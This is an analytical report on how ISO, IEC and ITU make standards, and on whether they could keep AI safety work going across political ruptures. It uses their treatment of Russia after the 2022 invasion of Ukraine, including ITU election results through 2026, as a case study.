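# International standards bodies as politically insulated venues for AI safety work

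## How ISO, IEC and ITU make standards, and why they might survive a political break

A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Standards let a bank card from one country work in a machine in another, and let two laboratories that test the same product compare their results. Their use is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The three best-known international standards organisations are based in Geneva. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers almost every field, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) covers telecommunications.

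ISO, IEC and ITU all now work on artificial intelligence, ISO and IEC mainly through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Engineers from the United States, China and Russia have sat on the same standards committees for decades, although relations between their countries often break down. Some people in AI governance hope that these committees could keep working through a diplomatic rupture, so that work on AI safety could continue there when governments have stopped talking. How plausible this is depends first on the three bodies' rules, which differ considerably.

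### Two associations and a treaty organisation

According to the 2026 edition of its Statutes, ISO is a not-for-profit, non-governmental association under the Swiss Civil Code, the same legal form that a local club in Switzerland would use. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as ANSI for the United States, SAC for China and GOST R for Russia. Each full member has one vote. Since October 2012, only bodies from countries that the United Nations recognises can join, so ISO does not itself decide what counts as a country.

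The IEC has the same basic design, with "national committees" as members. ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) describes ISO and IEC as "non-treaty" organisations. The United States belongs to ISO through ANSI and to the IEC through a separate US National Committee. On committees that ISO and IEC run together, such as Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1) for information technology, a country represented by different bodies in each organisation still sends one delegation and casts one vote.

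ISO is a non-governmental association, but some of its members are government agencies. The US member, ANSI, is a private non-profit organisation, while the Chinese and Russian members are state agencies. A government can therefore convey its wishes to an ISO committee through its national standards body, without involving diplomats.

Unlike ISO and IEC, the ITU is a treaty-based specialised agency of the United Nations, with 194 member states. Companies and universities can also join and do much of the drafting, but governments hold the formal power. Its standards arm, ITU-T, produces standards called Recommendations. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly sets the topics every four years, and study groups then write the Recommendations (ITU, 2024).

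### One standard, from proposal to publication

ISO and IEC committees follow a shared rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. Until recently each organisation had its own supplement to it, and JTC 1 had a third. The 21st edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) replaced all of these with a single text. *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) gave 5 October 2026 as the date the new edition would take effect, so earlier editions applied to disputes before then.

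Suppose Canada's national body wants an international standard for testing image-recognition software. It fills in a form, attaches a first draft or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. The chair of the relevant committee and its secretariat (the national body that administers the committee) check that the proposal is complete. Then the committee's participating members, or P-members, vote on whether to start the work. P-members must vote and contribute, while observing members, or O-members, may only follow the work and comment.

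This new-project ballot normally lasts 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the proposal, and at least five of those in favour must also name experts who will do the work, or four if the committee has 16 or fewer P-members. Abstentions do not count, and a "no" counts only if the member justifies it in writing. The secretariat may not judge whether the justification is a good one, so a member that opposes a project for foreign policy reasons can give almost any justification and still have its vote counted.

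If the proposal passes, the project leader and the experts write a working draft in a working group led by a convenor. The committee may also appoint a project editor to keep the text in order. National bodies appoint the experts, but under the Directives the experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent the body that appointed them. A stricter rule applies to the convenor, the project leader, the editor, and the committee's chair and secretariat, who must act "in a purely international capacity".

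Once the working group agrees on a text, the secretariat sends it to all P-members and O-members as a committee draft. Members have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. Revised drafts follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree and skipping it would not lower the quality of the text.

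ISO's or IEC's head office then sends the draft to every national body in the organisation, including those not on the committee, for a 12-week vote called the enquiry ballot. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes in response to comments, the chair can put the revised text to a second enquiry vote or register it as a final draft. All national bodies have six weeks to vote yes or no on a final draft, and its technical content can no longer change. Head office publishes an approved text within six weeks.

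Head office automatically cancels a project that has spent more than 36 months in the work programme without reaching the final-draft stage, unless the committee has obtained the one extension allowed, of up to 12 months. Opponents who lack the votes to defeat a project could therefore try to prolong discussion until the deadline passes, though they would need a chair who lets the rounds of comment continue.

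### What counts as agreement

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Participants must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity.

"Sustained opposition" is a view that an important part of the interests concerned maintains at minuted meetings, and that is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection meets that description. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can record it and proceed, because sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". When the chair doubts whether consensus exists on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can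 settle the matter. A member that loses may appeal.

The Directives do not specify whether one large country is by itself an "important part" of the interests concerned, so the leaders decide case by case. A chair would probably find it hard to dismiss an objection from a country that makes most of the products the standard would cover, even if the rules allowed it.

The enquiry ballot leaves less to judgement. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes are against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes without technical comments.

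If 40 P-members vote, no other national body does, and every "no" comes with technical comments, the draft passes with ten "no" votes but fails with eleven, which is more than one-quarter of the total. The two-thirds rule does not affect the result, because the 29 remaining votes are 72.5 per cent of the total. A state that wanted to block the draft would therefore need ten others to vote with it.

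The number of "no" votes needed to block a draft depends on turnout. If ten of the 40 P-members abstain, eight are enough. Since every national body may vote at this stage, a draft can have the support of all 40 P-members and still fail if fourteen bodies from outside the committee vote against it. At turnouts like these, the 27 member states of the European Union could block any draft by voting together, while the United States, China and Russia would each need other countries to vote with them.

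A political "no" is also more likely to be challenged at this stage than in the new-project ballot. If a member's comments are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary must contact that member within two weeks, and if they cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the technical management board, which oversees all committees. A government that wants to keep a subject out of ISO and IEC therefore does best to object in the new-project ballot, when nobody examines its reasons. It needs more allies there, though, because refusing a new project takes fourteen "no" votes when 40 P-members vote.

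### How the ITU differs

Most ITU-T Recommendations go through a quick procedure, in which the text is circulated for a four-week last call and is approved if nobody sends substantive comments. Recommendations with policy or regulatory implications go through a slower, traditional process set out in Resolution 1 of ITU's standardization assembly. Member states' delegations at the study group's meeting must approve the text unopposed, so one government can block it by maintaining its objection.

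At the ITU, a single government has something close to a veto on matters that governments care about, although nobody has much reason to object to dry technical work. This is close to the reverse of the position in ISO and IEC.

Leading posts at the ITU are political too. Every four years the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest body, elects the Secretary-General, the other top officials and the 48 states that sit on the ITU Council. Governments vote by secret ballot, with one vote per state, after campaigns in which foreign ministries trade support. ISO's members also elect a president and a council, but those members are standards bodies. A country that has fallen out with most others can lose every ITU election it contests and still remain a full member.

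### The argument for insulation

Sergio Mujica, ISO's Secretary-General, wrote of "upholding collaboration across borders as a driver for peace" in a letter to members about Russian experts in technical committees. The case for taking this hope seriously has four premises, some stronger than others.

A working group consists of engineers and other specialists whose task is to agree on a test method or a definition, not to speak for their foreign ministries. They also have a duty to act in a personal or international capacity. That duty does not bind the national bodies, which choose the experts and cast the ballots, and some of which belong to governments. The drafting is therefore probably well protected from politics, and the voting much less so.

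Equal votes are the second premise. Since no member of ISO or IEC has a veto, no member can halt the work by voting against it, and walking out achieves even less. A P-member that fails to vote in a required ballot, or that misses two successive meetings and has no expert on the work, first gets a reminder. If it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks, it drops to observer status, and it can ask for its old status back after 12 months. Meanwhile the others carry on. (Equality is less complete higher up. ISO's *List of Resolutions Adopted by the General Assembly, 12 September 2024* (2024) confirms a ranking for seats on the ISO Council in which the size of a member's dues has 60 per cent of the weight. The number of committee secretariats it runs and the number of committees in which it is a P-member have 20 per cent each.)

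Third, the standards are public and voluntary. Anyone can buy a finished standard, so a country that shares a committee with a rival gives away few secrets through the text itself. Under the ISO Statutes, a standard is a recommendation that each member is free to ignore, so a country that loses an argument in committee loses little.

Standards work is not always low-stakes. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are generally supposed to base their technical rules on international standards, so a voluntary standard can end up determining which products a country may sell abroad. This matters for using standards to govern AI, because these committees avoid conflict partly because the stakes are low. A standard that really constrained the developers of powerful AI systems would raise the stakes, and governments would have more reason to fight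 over it the more effective it was.

The last premise is that members have no routine way to expel one another over foreign policy. This is roughly true of ISO, though less so than it was a few years ago. Under ISO's Statutes, membership ends when a member resigns or does not pay its dues, or when the Council excludes it "for cause", which the Statutes do not define. They do not list war or sanctions as grounds for exclusion, but they do not prevent the Council from treating either as cause.

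The 2026 edition of the Statutes also lets the Council suspend "certain rights" of a member if "the best interest of the Organization" requires it, following ISO's separate Rules of Procedure. The 2018 and 2022 editions had no such clause, so the members must have added it later. They amended the Statutes in 2023, according to ISO's *List of Resolutions Adopted by the General Assembly, 21 September 2023* (2023), and again in 2025 after a review of governance, according to ISO's *List of Resolutions Adopted by the General Assembly, 9 October 2025* (2025). Neither list gives the wording of the changes or a reason for them. The dates alone do not show that the clause is connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

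Whatever the motive, the change makes a considerable practical difference, because an organisation with no option milder than expulsion will usually do nothing. ISO now has a milder option, and its Council of 21 voting members, not the full membership, decides whether to use it. However, the same 2026 Statutes keep Russian as an official language alongside English and French, and the Russian member body is still responsible for supplying the official Russian texts.

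Failure to pay dues is the only way a member can lose its place in ISO without a political decision. Under the 2019 Rules of Procedure, ISO suspended any member body that had not paid its dues by 31 December, starting the next day. A suspended member cannot vote or sit in any ISO organ. Under the August 2021 version, ISO ended the membership of any member that left three consecutive subscriptions unpaid. Sanctions that blocked bank transfers could in principle force a country out this way without an ISO vote on its conduct.

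### Four questions for each case

An organisation can be well insulated in one respect and poorly in another, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every dispute.

Formal membership is the easiest thing to check and, given the Statutes, the most likely to survive a political break. But it can mislead, because a member may remain listed while its experts cannot get visas or their employers forbid them to attend.

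Leadership posts are more exposed than seats because they expire, so a hostile bloc can wait for a term to end instead of expelling anyone. A subcommittee's chair serves for at most six years, with extensions of up to three years, and needs the approval of two-thirds of the voting P-members in the parent committee. If 40 of them vote, 14 opponents can block a candidate. Convenors must be reappointed at least every three years. A secretariat is more secure, because a national body can lose it involuntarily only if it persistently fails in its duties.

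We can judge whether the technical work continued by checking whether projects kept moving through their ballots, whether standards were published, and whether both sides of the dispute contributed to them. Work that continues because one side has stopped participating shows some continuity, but not cooperation between rivals.

The fourth question is whether the work mattered for safety. Without it, the other three are too easy to satisfy, because rivals who can still agree on paper sizes may not be able to agree on AI safety. A shared vocabulary would help somewhat, since people who mean different things by "risk" will make little progress together. A common method for testing whether an AI system is dangerous would help much more, as would a requirement to report systems that are.

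## March 2022: ISO and IEC keep Russia as a member while the European bodies cut it off

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Both countries belonged to ISO, and the Russian standards agency, GOST R, ran some of ISO's technical committees. Experts from countries now imposing sanctions on Russia sat on those committees, and Russian experts sat on committees that those countries ran. Within a month, ISO and IEC had decided to keep Russia as a member, while the European standards bodies had decided to cut it off.

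### What Russia agreed to

Mujica (2022), in *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*, told all ISO members on 8 March that ISO had postponed every technical meeting under Russian leadership until further notice, "in agreement with our member in Russia". He announced no other measure against Russia. He offered to support the Ukrainian member's standards work as necessary, and wrote that ISO remained committed to "hearing all voices in our technical community".

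Philippe Metzger, who held the same post at the IEC, sent his members a similar letter at about the same time. Russia's national committee had agreed to suspend the technical committee activities in which it had a leading role. Metzger called the IEC "an open and neutral platform for technical work and global collaboration", and said its senior officers wanted a special meeting of the IEC Board to discuss the matter further.

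Neither man named an aggressor. In his first letter, Mujica referred only to "the current situation in Russia and Ukraine", but two weeks later he wrote of "the ongoing war in Ukraine".

The IEC's measure looks broader than ISO's. A committee that cannot meet can still circulate drafts and hold ballots by correspondence, as long as its secretariat does the paperwork, but presumably not if all its activities have stopped. Metzger seems to have seen the problem, because he added that IEC staff would look for ways to limit the damage to the affected committees.

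Russia's agreement to stop leading meetings spared both organisations a legal difficulty. In 2022 ISO could not yet suspend only some of a member's rights, and it had no obvious rule that allowed it to order GOST R to stop.

Neither Mujica nor Metzger explained who had proposed the arrangement, or what would have happened if the Russians had refused. But GOST R had good reasons to accept. If Western experts had boycotted meetings under Russian leadership, the committees might have stopped work, and other members could then have argued that the Russian secretariats were not doing their job. Postponement let Russia keep the posts, although it could not make much use of them.

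Not holding meetings also helped the countries that might have boycotted them, since members that stay away can drop to observer status.

The arrangement covered only the committees that Russia led. Russia sat on many others, where its experts could take part as before. An American or German engineer on one of those committees now had to worry that attending might break the law.

### Whether Western experts could lawfully attend

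ISO declined to say whether taking part in its technical work might infringe sanctions. In his second letter, on 22 March, Mujica acknowledged members' concern about this and wrote that the implications "need to be assessed at a national or regional level". This was reasonable, since a Swiss association cannot tell an American company what American law allows. But it left the legal risk with the experts and their employers, who might decide that a standards meeting was not worth it.

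The United States had faced this question before, because Iran and Sudan had been under American embargoes for years while belonging to the same standards organisations as it did. According to ANSI's *OFAC Further Clarifies Its 2012 Guidance on US Participation* (2016), the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions, told ANSI in August 2012 that work on international standards was either exempt as "informational materials" or covered by a general licence. This licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for, allows Americans to collaborate with people in embargoed countries on written publications. In March 2016 OFAC also confirmed in writing that international standards work did not violate its Sudan sanctions.

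For sanctions purposes, the Treasury treated writing a standard as something like co-writing a book. It allowed Americans to take part even though it knew that member bodies in embargoed countries contributed to ISO and IEC standards and later adopted them at home.

In a letter of 8 March 2022, ANSI applied the Treasury's guidance on Iranian experts to Russians. Americans could work on standards with Russians if the process was open and nobody shared proprietary or export-controlled information. Separate limits applied to sanctioned persons, so an American probably ran less risk in a working group with a Russian professor than with an engineer from a sanctioned company. Mujica repeated the conditions about openness and information to all ISO members in his second letter.

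The reasoning was sensible, but it was a private organisation's advice and rested on guidance about other countries. The Treasury could have treated Russia differently.

The European position was less certain. DIN (2022), Germany's national standards body, had received many questions from experts who sat on committees with Russians. It could not offer a legal assessment, so it and two other German bodies, the economics ministry and DKE, which represents Germany in the IEC, put the question to the European Commission. By 18 March, DIN had "initial feedback" that ISO meetings could count as "multilateral or regional meetings" and that experts from the EU could attend them even if Russian or Belarusian representatives were present. Presumably, an expert at such a meeting was considered to be taking part in an organisation with many members, not supplying a service to Russia.

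Four days later Mujica still wrote only that Commission officials had "informally indicated" this, and that ISO had received no final statement. National authorities enforce EU sanctions, and an informal remark by officials in Brussels would not bind them. A German company asking whether its engineer could attend a meeting would have learned that ISO left the question to Europe, DIN could not assess it, and the Commission thought the answer was probably yes.

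In the same announcement, DIN stopped selling and licensing standards to Russia, citing the European sanctions. German engineers could still work with Russian colleagues on international standards. DIN's decision cannot have cut Russia off from ISO's standards, because GOST R could still obtain them as a member.

These legal permissions are broadest for work that anyone could read. A committee debating the definition of "risk", or how to report the accuracy of an image classifier, would easily meet the American conditions. Information about an unreleased AI model, or an unpublished technique for getting a model to help with weapons, might well be proprietary or controlled, in which case the American guidance would not protect participants. The permission that let Americans and Russians keep working together in 2022 would therefore probably not cover some of the most useful exchanges about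 AI safety.

### The European bodies cut ties

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. Their members are the national standards organisations and electrotechnical committees of the EU countries and some of their neighbours, so DIN, for example, belongs to both CEN and ISO. CEN and CENELEC moved much faster than the international bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Cooperation with DSTU, BELST, Rosstandart, EASC* (2022) records that their joint Presidential Committee opened a consultation on 2 March and had a unanimous result the next day.

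The committee immediately suspended the cooperation agreements with GOST R and with BELST, the standards body of Belarus. It stopped two pilot projects, on lifts and on lighting, with a Eurasian standards council that includes Russia. It also reaffirmed its support for Ukraine's standards body and encouraged technical committees to fully support Ukrainian experts.

Cinzia Missiroli, CEN and CENELEC's director for standardisation, then told the officers of all technical committees that staff were removing every account through which experts from the suspended organisations could reach working documents. She asked the officers to make sure that any Russians and Belarusians taking part informally, without an account, also lost access to the committees and their papers.

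At first the break seemed to affect countries with which CEN and CENELEC had no dispute. The Eurasian council's twelve members include Ukraine. Missiroli had to clarify that the separate agreements with Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Ukraine remained valid, and that experts from those countries could still take part.

CEN and CENELEC gave up little. Each expected to lose €22,360 in 2022 from the suspended Belarusian agreements. The pilot projects were perhaps a greater loss, since standards for lifts are largely about safety.

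One reason the European and international responses differed is that Russia was never a member of CEN or CENELEC. It had a contract with them, which a single committee could suspend, whereas ISO would have had to vote to remove a member. The same national bodies also belonged to both the European organisations and ISO. CEN and CENELEC cut off GOST R in early March, and two weeks later DIN was telling German experts that they could probably keep meeting Russians at ISO. So the unanimous European vote is not good evidence that these bodies wanted Russia out of standards work everywhere.

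However, the legal form of Russia's ties cannot be the whole explanation. CEPT, an association of European postal and telecommunications regulators, did have Russia and Belarus as members, and it suspended both indefinitely on 17 March. According to Access Partnership's *CEPT has Suspended Russia and Belarus* (2022), 34 members supported the proposal; CEPT then covered 46 countries. European governments were also acting together at the ITU. On 22 March, Newman (2022) reported in *US, EU prevent Russians from heading ITU sub-committees on international standards* that the EU and the United States had kept Russians from leading sub-committees there.

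CEPT's members were European regulators, and most of their governments opposed the invasion. ISO's members came from every continent, and many of their governments, including those of China and India, had not joined the sanctions. An organisation seems able to suspend a member quickly when most of the other members are on the same side. This is somewhat encouraging about ISO as a place to keep rivals working together, and discouraging about smaller clubs of like-minded states.

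Europe's third standards organisation, ETSI, works on telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC instructed their Director General to inform ETSI, ISO, the IEC and the European Commission of their decisions. It is less clear how ETSI then treated its own Russian participants.

Even the European break was incomplete, because CEN adopts many ISO standards as European ones. A Russian expert who had lost access to CEN's documents could still help write an ISO text that later became a European standard.

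### Standards Australia asks for more

Some of ISO's members thought it had done too little. Nestor (2022), in *Standards Australia condemns Russian invasion of Ukraine*, reported that Karen Batt, head of international work at Standards Australia, believed ISO and the IEC should condemn the violence and support the global effort to press Russia to stop its invasion. Standards Australia had told both organisations its views.

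It proposed only to keep supporting Australians who contributed to international standards and to respect the decision of anyone who did not want to work alongside Russian institutions. Batt's reported statement contains no demand for Russia's exclusion and no threat that Australia would withdraw.

ISO and the IEC had already answered that they are neutral platforms for technical work. There is a decent argument for this position. International standards are useful mainly because countries that disagree about other things use the same ones. If ISO had passed judgement on this war, members would have expected it to pass judgement on others, and its Statutes contain no test for deciding which wars to judge. ISO's handling of Russian-led committees also depended on GOST R's agreement, which ISO might have lost by issuing a formal condemnation.

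GOST R is an agency of the government that ordered the invasion, so its seat represents that government as well as Russian engineers. ISO was also not treating its members identically, since it had postponed the meetings of only one of them. In practice, ISO's neutrality meant that it would not judge the war or remove a member because of it, but would make adjustments that the member accepted.

That version of neutrality had some value to the Russian government. In September 2022 Anton Shalaev, the head of GOST R, led a Russian delegation to ISO's General Assembly in Abu Dhabi, the first held in person for three years. According to the Russian Standardization Institute (2022), which sent three of the delegates, Shalaev said that international standardisation operated independently of politics, that Russia remained a member of ISO and the IEC with complete access to all standards, and that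 it kept its rights to hold chairs and secretariats.

Batt's complaint is therefore hard to dismiss on moral grounds. But ISO's approach was probably better than hers at keeping Russian experts in the same working groups as Western ones.

### Three failed bids for new posts

Shalaev's claim about leading posts was true in a narrow sense, because GOST R could hold secretariats and apply for more. In the summer of 2022 it applied for at least three, and ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2022* (2022) shows that it lost each time.

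| Committee looking for a secretariat | Date of decision | Bidders | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of gases | 13–14 June 2022 | China, Russia | China |
| Supporting technologies, under the committee on quality management | 21 June 2022 | Australia, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Russia | Australia |
| Personal safety equipment, under the committee on small craft | 25 July 2022 | China, France, Russia | France |

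In each case the board thanked GOST R for its offer and gave no reason for choosing another bidder. Russia may have lost these posts because of the war, but three defeats are weak evidence of that. If every bidder had had an equal chance, Russia would have lost all three contests about 27 per cent of the time. China bid for the same three secretariats and lost two of them. The winners, Australia, China and France, also had an advantage unrelated to the war, since all three had members on the board that made the decision.

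There was also a practical objection to the Russian bids. In March ISO had postponed all meetings under Russian leadership "until further notice". If the postponement was still in force in June and July, any new committee the board gave Russia would have been unable to meet. The board could have rejected the bids for this reason alone, without taking any view of the war. The postponement protected Russia's existing posts, but it may have made it harder for Russia to win new ones.

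Sanctions alone do not seem to disqualify a country from leading a committee. In August and September 2022 the same board renewed the terms of two committee chairs nominated by Iran's standards body. Between the invasion and late September the board appointed or reappointed 33 technical committee chairs, and GOST R had nominated none of them. But GOST R had also nominated none of the 15 chairs the board approved in the week before the invasion, so the war does not explain the absence. These counts exclude subcommittee chairs, whom the parent committees approve.

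Russia does not appear to have lost any of its existing secretariats by 26 September 2022. Up to that date, the board moved five secretariats from one country to another: the three in the table, and those for boilers and industrial chains, which both went to China. ISO does not name the outgoing country in any of the five resolutions, and nothing in them suggests that it was Russia. The board also passed no resolution that took a post away from Russia because of the invasion.

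Neither the board's resolutions nor Shalaev's account gives the total number of secretariats or committee memberships Russia held before or after the invasion, so they cannot show whether its position shrank overall. The only figure Shalaev gave was for 2021, the last full year before the invasion, when ISO and the IEC adopted what he called a post-Soviet record of four Russian-initiated standards. He added that the number of Russian-led drafts was still growing, but gave no figure for 2022.

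Russia also continued to sit on ordinary ISO groups with its opponents. ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 70* (March 2022) lists Russia's standards body, GOST R, among the 22 members of an advisory group on smart farming, along with the American, British, German and Australian standards bodies. In August the board extended the group's mandate to January 2023 without changing its membership.

### No recorded vote on exclusion

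ISO and the IEC barely mentioned the war in their formal decisions, although Russia and Ukraine were both members. ISO's technical management board met on 1–3 March 2022, in the first week of the war, and none of the 16 resolutions it adopted dealt with Russia.

The IEC Board met on the day of the invasion and the day after. IEC's *Confirmed decisions taken by correspondence in 2022 to date* (2022) covers that meeting and, unsurprisingly, does not mention Russia. Neither does the IEC's (2022) separate list of the Board's decisions of 16–17 June, which concern matters such as performance targets and the venue of a meeting in Mexico. Decisions 13 to 27 appear in neither list, and if the Board held the special meeting that Metzger's letter proposed, its decisions would be among them. The June list therefore shows only that Russia's position was not up for decision by the summer.

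ISO's Council could have excluded Russia. It met in Abu Dhabi on 21 September 2022, during the General Assembly that Shalaev's delegation attended. ISO's *List of Resolutions Adopted During the 119th Council Meeting* (2022) contains 13 resolutions, including ones that promoted St Kitts and Nevis to full membership and raised the Treasurer's pay. The Council took no decision about Russia or about any Ukrainian request to exclude it. The list would not show a request that never came to a vote, or anything the Council decided when it met in June.

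In one of the 13 resolutions, the Council approved new working methods for itself and asked Mujica to draft the amendments to the Statutes and the Rules of Procedure that these required. ISO's members amended the Statutes a year later, in September 2023. That amendment may therefore have begun as a routine procedural change, which weakens the suspicion that ISO was preparing a way to suspend Russia. It doesn't rule this out, because the clause on suspending a member's rights may have had a different origin.

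It is also unclear when the Russian-led committees began to meet again, or whether all of them did. Mujica and Metzger set no end date. Shalaev said in September 2022 that Russia's rights to chairs and secretariats were preserved, but he did not say that the committees were meeting. A country can keep a committee's secretariat while the committee's meetings are on hold.

A long pause would have put projects at risk, because ISO cancels those that miss their deadlines. In June 2022 its technical management board decided to tighten this rule by removing a six-month grace period, starting in May 2023. The board had passed special measures during the COVID-19 pandemic to help committees that could not meet normally, but its resolutions up to late September 2022 contain nothing similar for the committees under Russian leadership. Those committees could still try to finish their drafts by correspondence,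 but other countries' projects were at risk along with Russia's, because a committee's secretariat serves all of its members.

### Russian nominees in 2026

Four years after the invasion, GOST R was still nominating people for ISO roles, and other members were still accepting them. In early 2026 ISO/TC 154, the committee on standards for commerce, industry and administration, wanted liaison representatives to three other committees. One of these was SC 42, the joint subcommittee on AI, where Russia also has its own seat. The Russian and South Korean standards bodies nominated candidates. ISO/TC 154's *Appointment of the liaison representatives from TC 154* (2026) records that the committee appointed two people to the SC 42 role after a ballot from 4 March to 2 April. Seven participating members approved, none objected and 12 abstained.

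The abstentions could mean that most members did not want to endorse a Russian but did not want a fight about it, or equally that most did not care who the liaison was. Since 2022 the ISO/IEC Directives have encouraged national bodies to abstain when they have no agreed national position or no expert input on a ballot, so many abstentions on a minor appointment are not surprising. No member voted against the appointment, though any that wanted to keep Russians out of even small roles could easily have done so.

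## Russia at the ITU, 2022 to 2026: membership kept, elections lost

Governments have treated Russia more harshly at the ITU than national standards bodies have at ISO and the IEC. Russia is still a member state, so it can vote at conferences and send delegates to any study group. But it lost all five elections it contested at the Plenipotentiary Conferences of 2022 and 2026, and its opponents reportedly kept its candidates out of leading study-group posts in 2022 and 2024.

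Expelling Russia would have been difficult because the ITU's Constitution contains no procedure for it, although governments voted in the 1960s and 1970s to bar apartheid South Africa from ITU conferences. Russia's opponents could act more easily through elections, where governments vote in secret and don't have to give a reason.

### Study-group posts in Geneva and New Delhi

The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which appoints the study groups' chairs and vice-chairs, opened in Geneva at the start of March 2022, days after the invasion. According to Newman, this is where the EU and the United States stopped Russians from leading sub-committees.

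The next assembly met in New Delhi in October 2024. According to h.ua's *Росія змагається за дві керівні посади в Міжнародному союзі електрозв'язку* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of press reports, Ukraine blocked Russia's candidates for leading study-group posts for 2025 to 2028. The digest attributes this to Ukrainian sources and gives no names or details, and Ukraine has an interest in claiming the credit. The claim is still plausible, because assemblies normally fill these posts by agreement among delegations rather than by ballot, so one determined government can hold up a nomination.

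These posts matter because a study group's chair runs its meetings, proposes the agenda and judges whether delegates have agreed. The chair and vice-chairs also influence how the group divides its work and whom it appoints as rapporteurs, who lead the drafting of particular Recommendations.

A member country without an elected post can still submit proposals, comment on drafts, and block a Recommendation with policy implications by objecting to it. Russia therefore kept most of its ability to obstruct the work, though it lost much of its influence over the direction.

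Russian experts could still contribute to the study groups after 2022. It is unclear whether they contributed as much as before. Finding out would require counting the Russian documents submitted to each group before and after the invasion.

Russia stayed active in the ITU's work on radio. In 2025 it commented on draft rules from the Radio Regulations Board, the 12-member panel that interprets the ITU's radio treaty. According to ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025), the Board rejected the comments because Russia wanted to change the minutes of a 2023 conference. But the Board had already added a footnote addressing Russia's underlying concern about the term "neighbouring country". This is how a technical body normally treats a member, and the war does not seem to have affected how the Board treated Russia.

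### Bucharest: Russia loses about half its votes

In September 2022, the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who already ran the ITU's development bureau, as Secretary-General. She defeated Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy communications minister, by 139 votes to 25, according to the official ITU results. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022) reports that industry officials had expected her to win but were surprised by the margin.

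This result is an imperfect measure of how governments reacted to the war, because Bogdan-Martin was a well-known insider and the United States and Russia also disagreed about who should govern the internet. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026), written by a former US official, describes that dispute from the American side. The United States and its allies wanted companies, civil society and governments to keep governing the internet together, while Russia and China wanted governments to control it. Some states would probably have voted against Ismailov for that reason even in peacetime.

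The votes for the ITU Council and the Radio Regulations Board are better evidence, because Russia won seats on both in 2018. ITU's *Candidates* gives the 2018 figures.

| Votes for Russia or its candidate | 2018 | Bucharest, 2022 | Doha, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU Council | 136 (won) | 73 (lost) | 72 (lost) |
| Radio Regulations Board | 121 (won) | 57 (lost) | 58 (lost) |

The ITU reserves seats on the Council and the Board for each region. Russia's region, Eastern Europe and Northern Asia, has five seats on the Council and two on the Board. All member states vote on every seat, so Russia's neighbours cannot secure it a seat by themselves.

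Russia nominated Nikolay Varlamov for the Board all three times. In 2018 he received more votes than anyone else in his region. In 2022 he came fourth, with 64 fewer votes than in 2018, and Russia's Council vote fell by 63. Such similar losses in separate ballots suggest that about 60 governments had stopped voting for Russia, regardless of the seat.

Russia fell far short of winning a Council seat in Bucharest, where the Czech Republic took the region's last seat with 134 votes. ComNews, a Russian telecommunications trade publication, reports in *Без выигрыша* (2026) that Russia, and the Soviet Union before it, had sat on the Council since 1947.

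At least 48 of the 73 governments that supported Russia for the Council did not vote for Ismailov. Many states were apparently willing to give Russia a seat on the Council but not to have a Russian run the organisation.

### Doha: almost the same result

Before the 2026 conference in Doha, Russia's foreign and digital ministries announced that they meant to win back both seats. Russia did not contest the post of secretary-general, and Bogdan-Martin stood unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026).

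The other votes took place on 16 November. Varlamov, Russia's candidate for the Board, got votes from 58 of the 174 delegations that cast valid ballots, exactly a third. The winners, from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, got 111 and 70 votes, and Georgia's candidate got 69.

Russia also failed to win one of the 48 seats on the Council. It received 72 votes, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026), and Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania kept the region's five seats, which they had won in 2022. About a thousand delegates had come to Russia's lunch reception at the conference, according to *Агония в Дохе* (2026), an editorial by ComNews' chief editor, who was there.

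Yevhenii Tsymbaliuk, Ukraine's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, described the result as a message to Moscow that it would remain "isolated from main roads of international policy" if it did not stop its aggression. Reuters' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026), which quotes him, also notes that Russia failed to return to the UN Human Rights Council in 2023 and to win a seat on the World Health Organization's board in 2025.

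Other diplomats thought opposition to Russia was weakening. Farge (2026), in *Russia hopes to reduce its isolation*, quoted a Western diplomat who said before the vote that the UN system had "Ukraine fatigue". Another UN diplomat said some states did not want to oppose Russia openly because they wanted to normalise trade and security relations with it.

The vote counts support the ambassador's view, at least at the ITU. In four years Russia gained one vote for the Board and lost one for the Council. Varlamov finished closer to a seat, 12 votes behind second place instead of 19, but mainly because Kazakhstan's candidate received six fewer votes than in 2022.

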